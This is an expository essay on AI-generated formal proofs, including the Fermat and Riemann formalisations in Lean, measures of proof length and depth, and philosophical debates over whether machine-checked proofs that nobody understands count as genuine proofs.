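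This arrangement depends on the statements being true, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which exposed several false ones early. People sometimes suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. The agents underestimated their speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

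Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than that on its run, which used about six billion tokens (word fragments) of model output. Anthropic went much further than the proof he had promised his funder, which was only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide through the modern proof for human readers, and he doubted that Anthropic would write such a guide. He had already been 99.9 percent sure of the theorem, so he thought the formalisation added essentially nothing new to what was known about the mathematics. It does show that an AI system can formalise thousands of pages of literature in eleven days.

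Even on the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, though it has only about five times as many lines. The average line therefore took almost four times as long, so line counts are at best a rough guide to compile time. Moving between files was also slow, so he mostly read the project as web pages that Anthropic supplied.

### How the large projects compare

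Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, but smaller projects have sped up too. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, had AI agents formalise a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. The table lists this project alongside four famous theorems.

| Project | Lines | Time and labour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | about 500,000 | about 20 work-years by people | Hales |
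| sphere packing in 24 dimensions | about 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | announced about a week after the case of 8 dimensions | Hales |
| combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | one week, 30,000 AI agents | Gloeckle and colleagues |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days, dozens of AI agents | Anthropic |
| Riemann hypothesis, first version | 17 million | about six weeks on Alpöge's timeline, after earlier work | Lean and Mathlib communities |

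The Kepler project produced about 25,000 lines per work-year, and Anthropic's agents averaged over a million lines a day. This comparison exaggerates the speed-up, because AI systems write wordier code. Anthropic's total includes about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate, and the sphere-packing code still proved the theorem after 60 percent of its lines were removed. The projects also used different proof assistants, so a line doesn't always contain the same amount of mathematics. Still, the difference is too large for any plausible correction to eliminate.

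### The de Bruijn factor

The standard measure of formal length against written length is the de Bruijn factor, which is the size of the formal proof divided by the size of the written one. It is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who created one of the earliest proof assistants. People usually convert the paper to plain text and compress both files first, so that blank lines and file formats don't distort the result.

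*Thinking Machines* (2025) puts the usual ratio of formal to written proof size at 5 to 10. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) consider 4 typical and 10 not unusual, but the ratio for their own proof was slightly below 1. The theorem concerns families of sets in which the union of any two members is also a member. It says that, for one type of family, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. The written proof takes a page, and the formal version takes about 270 lines, including some steps that the written proof left out.

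They say the figure is low because the necessary theory of sums of sets was already in Isabelle's library and Isabelle's automation found many of the small steps. The paper also includes a literature review and a bibliography, which makes the formal version look slightly shorter by comparison.

Their first reason explains why the factor for Fermat's Last Theorem is hard to interpret. If the denominator is Wiles's paper alone, the result mostly measures how much number theory Mathlib lacked in August 2026. Someone who formalised the same 129 pages on top of Anthropic's code would need to write far fewer lines.

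Lines per page are a cruder measure but are available for more projects. The one-page proof has about 270, the textbook has at most 260, and the Riemann proof has about 280 if its prose version ran to 60,000 pages. These similar figures suggest that the Fermat figure of 100,000 lines per page comes from the missing theory and has little to do with AI-written code being bloated. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because Alpöge admitted that he had let the prose version of the Riemann proof grow.

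Formal length is also a poor guide to how much human work remains. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) compares AI formalisations of two proofs, one written by a human expert and the other by an AI system. The formalisations were 1,938 and 2,071 lines long, and each cost about $140 in computing. But the AI-written proof needed more rounds of human review, because its looser style made it harder to match the formal definitions and theorem statements with the paper.

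### Minutes for a checker, years for a reader

In 3 minutes and 15 seconds on the Riemann proof, con-leche accepted 1,468,418 definitions and theorems, according to Sutherland, or about 7,500 a second. A person reading the 60,000-page prose version at ten pages a day would need over 16 years.

A human reader and con-leche do slightly different jobs. Compiling the code had already taken hours, and con-leche starts from a file in which every small step is explicit. The human reader has to fill in gaps, but also learns something. Sixty referees could finish in 100 days if each read 1,000 pages, but nobody would have read the whole argument, so they could miss an error in how two parts fit together.

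Length also makes human checking less reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that each page has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a serious gap that readers miss. A 50-page paper then has a 99.5 percent chance of having no such gaps. For a 60,000-page proof, the chance is 0.9999 to the power 60,000, or about 0.25 percent, so a single reading would not make it trustworthy, even if the readers were very careful.

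A kernel checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is. A longer proof has more chances to trigger a bug in the kernel, but a second checker can go through the whole proof in minutes. This is why mathematicians could be confident in the Riemann proof within a day, even though it was far too long to referee. The advantage of a formal proof is much smaller for a 20-page paper on a familiar subject.

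### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, published in 1936, makes it hard to defend any limit on the length of an acceptable proof. According to the theorem, some statements have short proofs in a stronger system of axioms but only enormously long ones in a weaker system.

An example shows how this can happen. Take a consistent system T that includes basic arithmetic, and let N be 10¹⁰⁰, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence G that refers to itself and says:

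"G has no proof in T with fewer than N symbols."

Suppose G had a short proof. Then checking that proof directly would let T prove that G has a short proof, which would refute G. A consistent system cannot both prove and refute the same sentence, so G has no short proof, and it is true.

T can prove G, but only with a very long proof, such as one that checks each of the finitely many strings with fewer than N symbols and verifies that none is a proof of G. No computer could ever write that proof down. If we add to T the axiom that T is consistent, the new system can carry out the argument in the previous paragraph, which takes a few pages even with every detail spelled out.

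The number 10¹⁰⁰ is only an example. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are theorems with a proof of length n in the stronger system and no proof in T shorter than f(n). Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave an argument for this in 1971. Let C be the new axiom, and take any sentence S. The stronger system proves "C or S" in a few steps, because C is an axiom. If f(n) limited the length of the shortest proof in T, a program could decide whether T proves "C or S" by searching every proof up to that limit. The program could then decide which sentences follow from T together with "not C". But T with "not C" is a consistent system that includes arithmetic, and no program can decide what such a system proves.

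The length of a proof depends on the axioms, so a rule that rejected proofs over 10,000 pages would reject some true theorems in one system and accept them in another. Length also depends on lemmas, smaller results that an author proves once and then reuses. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes an example that George Boolos published in 1984. Boolos found a valid inference in elementary logic that takes a few pages to derive with lemmas, but whose shortest derivation without them would not fit in the physical universe.

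The Riemann hypothesis may not need a long proof. Luke Sernau's compact edition is far shorter than the original code and needs no stronger axioms. Gödel's theorem shows only that some theorems have no short proof in a given system, and nobody has a general method for telling which ones.

### Short results from AI systems

AI systems have also settled famous problems with arguments that fit on a few pages, or even a few lines. The Jacobian conjecture says that a map given by polynomials has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near a point, is the same nonzero constant everywhere. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the three-dimensional counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

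A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture would be quick to check. A polynomial map over the complex numbers that never sends two points to the same place always has a polynomial inverse, so any counterexample must send two different points to the same place. Given the map and two such points, a reader computes the Jacobian determinant, confirms that it is a nonzero constant, and puts both points into the formulas. Computer algebra software does this in moments, and the reader doesn't need to know how anyone found the map.

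The invariant subspace problem also ended with a counterexample, but confirming this one requires a proof. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space) maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude's five-page paper of December 2026 constructs an operator that does not. Calculations with particular points cannot confirm this, because there are infinitely many subspaces to rule out. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that proof checkers accepted a formal version. A specialist can read five pages quickly but still has to follow the argument.

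The unit distance problem falls somewhere in between. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected the answer to grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than expected, by a factor that grows as a power of n. A reader has to check why the construction keeps working as n grows, because the claim covers infinitely many values of n and one drawn arrangement can't prove it.

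Kallel and El Louadi report that on the day of OpenAI's announcement, five mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, posted a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. They traced its main ideas to earlier work in number theory. The argument used a lot of prior theory, but these readers already knew it or could quickly look it up. The speed is a little misleading, though, because they had presumably seen the proof before the public did.

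Kallel and El Louadi contrast the unit distance proof with the Connes dispute and conclude that machine checking shifts the work onto scarce expert readers. Two cases can't establish that, especially since Kallel and El Louadi chose one of the quickest successes and the most disputed of ten later results. But the unit distance proof shows that a short argument with deep prerequisites can be quick to check if the right experts read it.

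### Making AI proofs shorter

Mathematicians are now simplifying longer proofs too, such as OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Quanta Magazine reports that Ben Green of Oxford developed an especially elegant version in conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to simplify Green's version further.

Bryce Kerr, who wrote one of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. Kevin Barreto, who wrote the three-page version, said he wanted to use more elementary classical methods rather than reduce the page count, and the proof got shorter as a result. A shorter, more elementary proof takes less time to read, and more people can read it. But if an author shortens a proof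 by citing a more advanced theorem, fewer people will be able to follow it.

Formal proofs also contain waste that a program can measure. Aryal compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library and looked at intermediate claims, which a proof establishes along the way and then uses. Naming such a claim adds a little text but avoids repeating its proof. If the claim's proof has p steps and the author uses it u times, naming it saves space only when (u − 1) × p is more than u + 1. Naming a claim that is used only once therefore saves no space. Naming a ten-step claim that is used twice saves ten steps and adds three.

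The study then compares how much each author's claims shorten a proof with how much a good choice of claims could have shortened it. Some of the repetition comes from automated tactics, whose output an author cannot reorganise, so the last column leaves out proofs that use them.

| Collection | Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims | Available shortening achieved | Same, without automation |
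|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 13% | 73% | 86% |
| human research projects | 26% | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 40% | 31% | 55% |
| Math Inc.'s sphere packing | 50% | 14% | 33% |

The AI-written proofs do worse in every column, though the human research projects come from only two efforts. But storing every repeated piece once would make OpenAI's proofs only about 18 percent smaller on average than versions with all intermediate claims expanded. Unless the Riemann code was very different from OpenAI's, removing repetition within individual proofs therefore can't explain why it shrank by more than 99 percent. Better arguments and more general lemmas probably account for most of that reduction.

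This measure counts two pieces as repeated only if they are identical, so it misses general lemmas. A mathematician who notices that ten similar calculations are all cases of one formula will prove the formula once and apply it ten times, which the measure does not capture. Aryal acknowledges this limitation.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared whole libraries instead. Four AI-generated libraries had between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. The higher ratio may not be specific to AI. Mathlib's contributors also maintain an archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, probably because nobody expects to build on those proofs.

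The archive does differ from the AI libraries in how often results are marked private, which in Lean means that no other file can use them. In the AI libraries, 14 to 37 percent of definitions and theorems are private, compared with only 3 percent in the archive. A kernel checks private results as easily as public ones, but anyone who needs a private lemma in another file has to prove it again, which increases the total amount of code.

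### Can a program measure conceptual depth?

Length is easy to count, but depth is harder to define. One option is to count the layers of earlier definitions and theorems that a result builds on. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measures these layers for the contents of Mathlib. It defines an item's depth as the number of steps in the longest chain of references from it down to the most basic symbols. The item's wrapped length is the number of symbols in its own text, and its unwrapped length is the number after replacing every reference with what it stands for, until only basic symbols remain.

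An item's wrapped length, which counts the symbols as written with named definitions, stays about the same at every depth. Its unwrapped length, which counts the symbols after every definition is expanded, roughly doubles with each extra layer. If each item uses the one below it twice, then after ten layers the full expansion contains 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, copies of the bottom item, even though each definition is one line long. The longest item in Mathlib expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, which takes around 345 doublings.

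No computer could store that expansion, but the kernel doesn't need it, because it checks each lemma once and then relies only on its statement. Human readers do much the same when they cite a theorem without rereading its proof. Depth therefore adds little to either kind of checking once someone has checked the lower layers, though a reader who doesn't know those layers has much more work to do.

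Asher and Pellegrino use a related measure, the longest chain of references that stays within one library. The median theorem in Mathlib has a chain of 15 within its own subject area, while the medians for the six other libraries range from 3 to 9. We can't conclude from this that AI-written mathematics is shallow, because two of those six libraries are human-written. Asher and Pellegrino warn that the number also depends on a library's size and age, and on how much it relies on other libraries. A library that takes its hard theorems from Mathlib will have short chains of its own. They use the measure to describe how a library is layered, not to judge its quality.

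Both ways of counting layers also depend on how people write proofs. Splitting a lemma in two may add a layer without adding an idea, and merging several lemmas into one long proof can remove layers. The counts also don't measure how hard an idea was to find. Mathematicians had been trying to prove or disprove the Jacobian conjecture since 1939, but the counterexample that settled it needs only polynomials, a determinant and a pair of points, so it would score as one of the shallowest results in this report's subject.

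## Whether a proof must be understood to be accepted

A machine check can establish that a formal proof is valid even if nobody understands how it works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis in late November that “we don’t even know why the theorem is true”. Some mathematicians and philosophers think code that nobody understands isn't a proof in the full sense, while others think reliability is what counts. A computer proof about colouring maps started a milder version of this argument fifty years ago.

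### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They later wrote that their unprecedented use of computers dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work.

The overall argument for the four colour theorem is easy to follow. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, you could shrink that country to a point, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. The smallest map therefore can't contain such a country, which mathematicians call a reducible configuration. To finish the proof, you need a list of reducible configurations such that every map contains at least one of them.

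In 1879 Alfred Kempe proposed a list of four configurations: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Every map contains at least one of these, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong. Percy Heawood discovered the error in 1890, according to Theorem of the Day. Appel and Haken used a list of well over a thousand larger configurations and showed by computer that each one is reducible.

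In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this result changed what mathematics is. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, a person can survey it, and someone could turn it into a formal derivation.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because a lifetime is too short to verify its calculations.
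3. Mathematicians believe the calculations because they trust the computer, and that trust depends on empirical facts about machines.
4. The theorem therefore rests partly on an experiment. We know it a posteriori, meaning partly from experience, and the concept of proof has to change to include it.

Paul Teller thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of checking it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if it is too complex for a colleague to follow, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently if it uses the same methods. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that people's calculations have an empirical side too, because a reader who accepts a long hand calculation assumes that somebody did it correctly. The four-colour proof was therefore not new in this respect. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that we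 know the theorem only a posteriori, but he argued that this does not make it less certain, because a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

Prawitz's position applies best to the Riemann proof. Machines checked every step, so premise 3 applies to the whole proof, but it doesn't follow that the proof is more likely to be wrong. People's views on this also depend on what they are used to. Appel recalled that when Haken's son presented the four-colour proof at Berkeley in 1977, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe 700 pages of hand calculations.

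Even premise 2 is open to doubt. Tanswell and Berg note in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that checking 1,482 configurations may not exceed human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. The comparison is a little unfair because checking a single configuration can take a great many calculations.

Tymoczko also used the word "survey" loosely. Secco and Pereira distinguish local surveyability, where a person can check each step, from global surveyability, where a person can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. Only local surveyability is a problem for the four-colour proof, because the argument about the smallest map explains why checking the configurations is enough. Both kinds are a problem for the Riemann code. Machines have checked each step, but in November 2026 nobody could fully explain why the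 steps together prove the theorem.

Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour theorem anyway. More than twenty years after the proof, Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still described it as "not yet fully understood". John McCarthy, a pioneer of computer science, had argued in *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that a more convincing and intelligible proof would need more use of the computer. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of 2005 supported at least his claim that more computing would make the proof more convincing. According to *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009), the formal proof's 60,000 lines cover even the steps that the written proof it followed only sketched or left to the reader. This removed doubts about mistakes, but the formal proof still goes through the configurations one by one, so it did not make the theorem much easier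 to explain.

### Proof as a source of understanding

William Thurston gave the best-known statement of the view that mathematicians prove theorems in order to understand mathematics. In a 1994 essay, he wrote that mathematicians have no quota of theorems to fill, and that they succeed if people come to understand mathematics better and think about it more clearly. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes the essay at length.

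Five years later Rav argued in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* that mathematical knowledge lies in ordinary proofs rather than in theorems or formal derivations. de Villiers (2003), in *הוכחה*, a Hebrew article for mathematics teachers, recounts Rav's thought experiment about PYTHIAGORA, a computer that can quickly tell its user whether any conjecture is true. Such a machine would make proofs obsolete if mathematicians wanted only theorems, but Rav held that they would still need proofs for the strategies and methods that theorems leave out.

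In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis says that the real innovation in his most original preprint was the language behind its Theorem 0.5, especially two definitions, rather than the theorem itself. He never published the preprint, but other papers have cited it dozens of times, and the language appears in a 700-page book. PYTHIAGORA could have confirmed the theorem without anyone inventing those definitions.

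This shows that understanding is valuable, but not that people need it before accepting a theorem as true. As Wilson recounts, Kempe's paper contained several important ideas that came back in later work, including the eventual proof. The paper therefore helped people understand the problem a good deal, but it did not prove the theorem, and anyone who relied on it in the 1880s was relying on a mistake. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof can be valuable for knowledge even if nobody could formalise it, and that being formalisable does not guarantee such value. Kempe's paper seems to support the first claim, though only if "value" means something other than establishing the result.

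Thurston's own work had a similar problem. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, recall that a 1993 paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used his theorem on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces as a cautionary tale. The insight was major, but the proofs were not complete enough, and Jaffe and Quinn thought this could block a field instead of inspiring it.

### A definition that excludes the Riemann code

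Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede want to keep both requirements. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which mathematicians can grasp and use, and hold that a genuine proof must be both. They first applied this to OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations. In December 2026 De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, took up the Riemann code. Together the two articles give an argument like this:

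1. Proofs are special in mathematics because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word.
2. People can have such reasons only if they can grasp the argument, share it and, in principle, check it for themselves.
3. A genuine proof must therefore be intelligible as well as valid.
4. Nobody can yet grasp the argument in the Riemann code, so it is not a genuine proof.

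Both philosophers accept that a Lean formalisation secures certainty, and De Toffoli had already argued in *Proofs for a Price* (2024) that people are fallible at checking proofs and need help. They object that certainty about an answer is not a solution. They compare OpenAI's "yes" to the "42" that a computer gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as the answer to the question of life, the universe and everything, though they admit that OpenAI provided much more.

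They also explain why mathematicians rarely needed the distinction before. Nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas that make the theorem true, so the two kinds of proof occurred together. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) offers the related explanation that proof may have become dominant because it was the only scalable way to check an intuition. If so, mathematicians never had to decide whether they valued the checking or the ideas, because they could not get one without the other.

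### Results that mathematicians already accept on trust

The weak point in this argument is premise 2, since mathematicians often accept theorems whose proofs they have not read. The computer scientist Richard Lipton writes in *the four color theorem* (2009) that he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof is correct, but not from first-hand knowledge. He knew Appel's son, and he admired Haken for saying that earlier mathematicians deserved most of the credit, writing that "someone like that deserves to be right."

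De Toffoli and Duede can reply that the theorem counts as proved because other people had read the argument and Lipton could have read it too, not because of Lipton's reasons. They concede that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields. The harder test for their view is a result whose whole proof no individual could follow even in principle, and mathematics has several such results.

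The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages across many papers. Tanswell and Berg report that even the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, but they expect experts to be able to fix them without substantial new mathematics. A computer search proved that a standard Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, by checking the possible arrangements of 16 clues and finding none that works. The search doesn't explain why the number is 17, yet Tanswell and Berg doubt that anyone still thinks it worth looking for an error.

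Whether De Toffoli and Duede's definition excludes these results depends on what "intelligible" means. The table applies three readings of the word to these results and to the Riemann code as it stood in late November 2026.

| Result | One person can grasp the whole proof | Experts together can grasp every part | Experts know why the method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| classification of finite simple groups | no | yes, apart from errors | yes |
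| four-colour theorem | no | no, a computer checked the cases | yes |
| 17-clue Sudoku theorem | no | no, a computer checked the cases | yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | no | no | only in outline |

The strictest reading would exclude all four, and the middle reading would exclude both of the older computer proofs. De Toffoli and Duede seem to mean the loosest, because they write of grasping the key insights that make a theorem true. On that reading, their definition fits what mathematicians already accept and still excludes the Riemann code. Readers know that the argument adapts Stepanov's method and that everything depends on one estimate, but can't yet explain why the estimate holds.

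This makes the exclusion temporary. If someone explains the estimate next year, the unchanged code will become part of a genuine proof. That makes sense if a proof is something people share as well as a text. The claim that "the Riemann hypothesis has no genuine proof" is then about what readers had understood by a certain date, and has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is false.

### Certificates and authority

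Trust in the Riemann proof differs from Lipton's in one way. An ordinary chain of trust leads back to people who have read the proof, or at least their own part of it, whereas the chain for the Riemann code leads back to programs and the people who ran them.

In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he thinks it matters whether people understand a proof. He starts from Descartes's method of accepting nothing until one is entirely convinced of it. This standard is too strict for most of life, but mathematicians can meet it because they study abstract objects. He also borrows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's idea that a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, who refuses to believe a claim unless the argument compels belief. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but a person who plays it gets more out of it. Friedman illustrates this with an example from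 Bessis. Someone who tries to picture a straight line meeting a circle at three points will fail, and the failure convinces them that two is the limit. A certificate for the same claim would give them the fact without the picture, which is why Friedman finds it an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism.

He is right about what the certificate leaves out, but "appeal to authority" is a misleading name for relying on it. Nobody else can rerun an eminent mathematician's judgement that a theorem is true, whereas anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the Riemann checks, using checkers by several programmers. Appel made a similar point about the four-colour theorem in 1984, in a passage that Secco and Pereira quote. He called its proof "easily replicable" because a worried reader could write a new program, type in the inputs and compare the results. Relying on such a result is closer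 to relying on a measurement that several laboratories have repeated than to taking an eminent mathematician's word.

Most people will never rerun a proof check themselves, so they depend on someone's word. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes their knowledge second-rate. Tyler Burge argued that a belief based on what others tell us can have a priori warrant, so it need not count as empirical merely because it came from someone else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later extended this work to computer-aided proofs. If Burge is right, a mathematician who believes the Riemann certificate may know the theorem a priori, contrary to Tymoczko. This would not satisfy Friedman, because he wants the trained intuition that comes from arguing with a proof, which no theory of testimony can supply.

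### Can AI-generated proofs give mathematical justification?

Tanswell and Berg go further than Friedman. They claim that proofs by large language models can never give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become, and that neither computer verification nor human checking can fix this. By mathematical justification they mean something more than good evidence. For example, a leading expert's word can be excellent evidence that a theorem is true, but it isn't a proof.

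One of Tanswell and Berg's arguments is that a long run of good proofs doesn't show that a language model has settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians, so we can't be confident that it will go on working as expected. The argument resembles a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition for those numbers and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. No record of past answers can show which rule the person was following.

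The doubt is reasonable for a proof in English, where a model might use "continuous" in a slightly wrong sense on page 40. It is much weaker for a Lean proof of a statement that people wrote, because Lean's check does not depend on Claude's concept of a zeta function, if it has one. If an AI system also wrote the definitions, the doubt applies again, as a question of statement fidelity, but that is a practical difficulty with particular files and does not justify the word "never".

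They also make a "reverse centaur" argument, named after a term for people who serve a machine instead of getting help from one. They claim that proofs by language models are harder to check than proofs by people, so human checking cannot provide justification that was missing before. Tao's essay gives some support to the claim that they are harder to check. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down, but AI-written proofs often present the routine and the difficult steps equally smoothly. Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young, and says that fighting through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

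However, a proof that is harder to check can still be checked. Anyone can multiply out the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and a specialist can read Claude's five pages on invariant subspaces line by line. A reader who follows every step of a short proof has the same reasons to believe the theorem whether a person or a program wrote it. To deny this, Tanswell and Berg would need to show that a proof's origin affects what its steps justify. Their argument is more convincing for long AI-written papers that nobody has formalised, where a tired referee may miss an error hidden in fluent prose.

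### Reliability and transferable proof

Thomas Hales, at the other end of the debate, wrote in October 2026 that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". People who use a theorem in engineering or cryptography need it to be true, and a formal proof gives more assurance of that than a referee can. Hales formalised the Kepler conjecture partly to confirm that his own argument, which was intelligible but hard to check, was a valid proof.

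If reliability were the only standard, though, mathematicians should also accept some arguments that they reject. The Miller–Rabin test is a fast way to check whether a large number n is prime. It builds on the fact that if n is prime and a is a smaller positive number, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For example, 2¹⁴ = 16,384 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime, and 2 is called a "witness" to this. Miller–Rabin uses a stricter condition, under which at least three quarters of the possible values of a are witnesses whenever n is composite.

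One test of whether a number n is prime picks k values at random and checks whether any of them is a witness, meaning a value that shows n is composite. Someone who finds no witness can be nearly sure that n is prime. *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) explains that a composite number passes the test with probability less than 1/4ᵏ, which for 20 values is less than one in a trillion. A long paper surely has a higher chance of containing an error. Mathematicians still don't regard the test as a proof that n is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued that they have no good grounds for this, given that they accept long, incomplete and partly computerised proofs.

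Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replied that acceptable proofs are transferable, meaning that a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step. The primality test lacks this property. A printout of 20 values with no witness among them would look the same if the author had searched for 20 non-witnesses and hidden the witnesses, so the reader has to trust the author that the values were chosen at random.

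A reader could pick 20 new values and repeat the test. *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* (Jackson, 2009) objects that parts of Easwaran's definition are unsuitable and argues that randomised arguments are transferable under any suitable definition. The objection has some merit, but a reader who repeats the test is collecting new evidence rather than learning from what the author wrote.

Some proofs that mathematicians accept also pose a problem for transferability. An expert who considered every step of the classification of finite simple groups would presumably stop at the first error. Tanswell and Berg point out that the complete proof of the four-colour theorem, with all its cases written out, seems transferable in principle, but that mathematicians used a computer because no expert could consider each step.

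The Riemann code is in the same position as that written-out proof. It contains every step and nothing depends on chance, so the only obstacle is its length, which can change. An expert who read 500 lines a day would finish the 76,000 lines of Luke Sernau's compact edition in about five months, not counting the parts of Mathlib it relies on. The work would be tedious, but afterwards nobody would have to take the kernel's check on trust. The expert might still not be able to explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The code could therefore be transferable in Easwaran's sense years before it is intelligible in De Toffoli and Duede's.

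### Tao's scale of digestion

Terence Tao treats understanding as a matter of degree. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he asks what mathematicians want when they try to solve a problem, and keeps finding that the answer is incomplete. He ends up with five stages:

1. Someone, or some system, generates a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
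3. An author explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it, usually with the help of referees and a journal.
5. The result enters the standard theory of its field, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Until recently mathematicians could concentrate on the first stage, because whoever found a hard proof could usually explain it, and the proof often brought a new technique. Tao thinks AI breaks this connection. Systems can now produce and verify proofs faster than people can explain or absorb them, and he calls the result "proof indigestion". In August the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-written submissions, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some of the people who submitted them admitted they weren't qualified to.

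In his post of 20 November, Tao applies the same idea to three results that Levent Alpöge had just announced, two of them with other mathematicians. Tao listed them from most to least digested. The first is a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, can blow up without any external force. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a readable paper with heavy AI assistance and formalised the proof in Lean. The second is a proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster that the Navier–Stokes equations can also blow up without a force, the problem most specialists had cared about all along. It too has a Lean formalisation, but its paper is "technically human-readable" and needs rewriting. The strategy is still clear: compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The result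 on the generalised Riemann hypothesis is last because it had only code.

All three results had formal proofs, so verification doesn't explain the order. An expert on fluids could already describe to colleagues how the Navier–Stokes proof works and would know what to try on a similar equation. Nobody could do the same for the Riemann proof, though Tao noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to ask.

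In his August essay, Tao proposed that a result should stay unpublished if its authors can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regarded a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of his argument, so the Riemann code doesn't meet Tao's condition for publication. Yet in November Tao called it a "Lean-only proof" without scare quotes. These statements are consistent if "incomplete" means that the later stages are missing. Tao can then say there is a proof with most of the work still to do, whereas De Toffoli and Duede would say there is no genuine proof yet.

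Describing acceptance in stages is more useful than a yes-or-no definition, because it separates results that such a definition would lump together. But the stages don't always follow in order. Mathematicians accepted the four-colour theorem and taught it to students long before anyone could claim to understand it fully, and nobody has yet found the "right" proof. The same could happen to AI results, especially ones that few people care about enough to explain.

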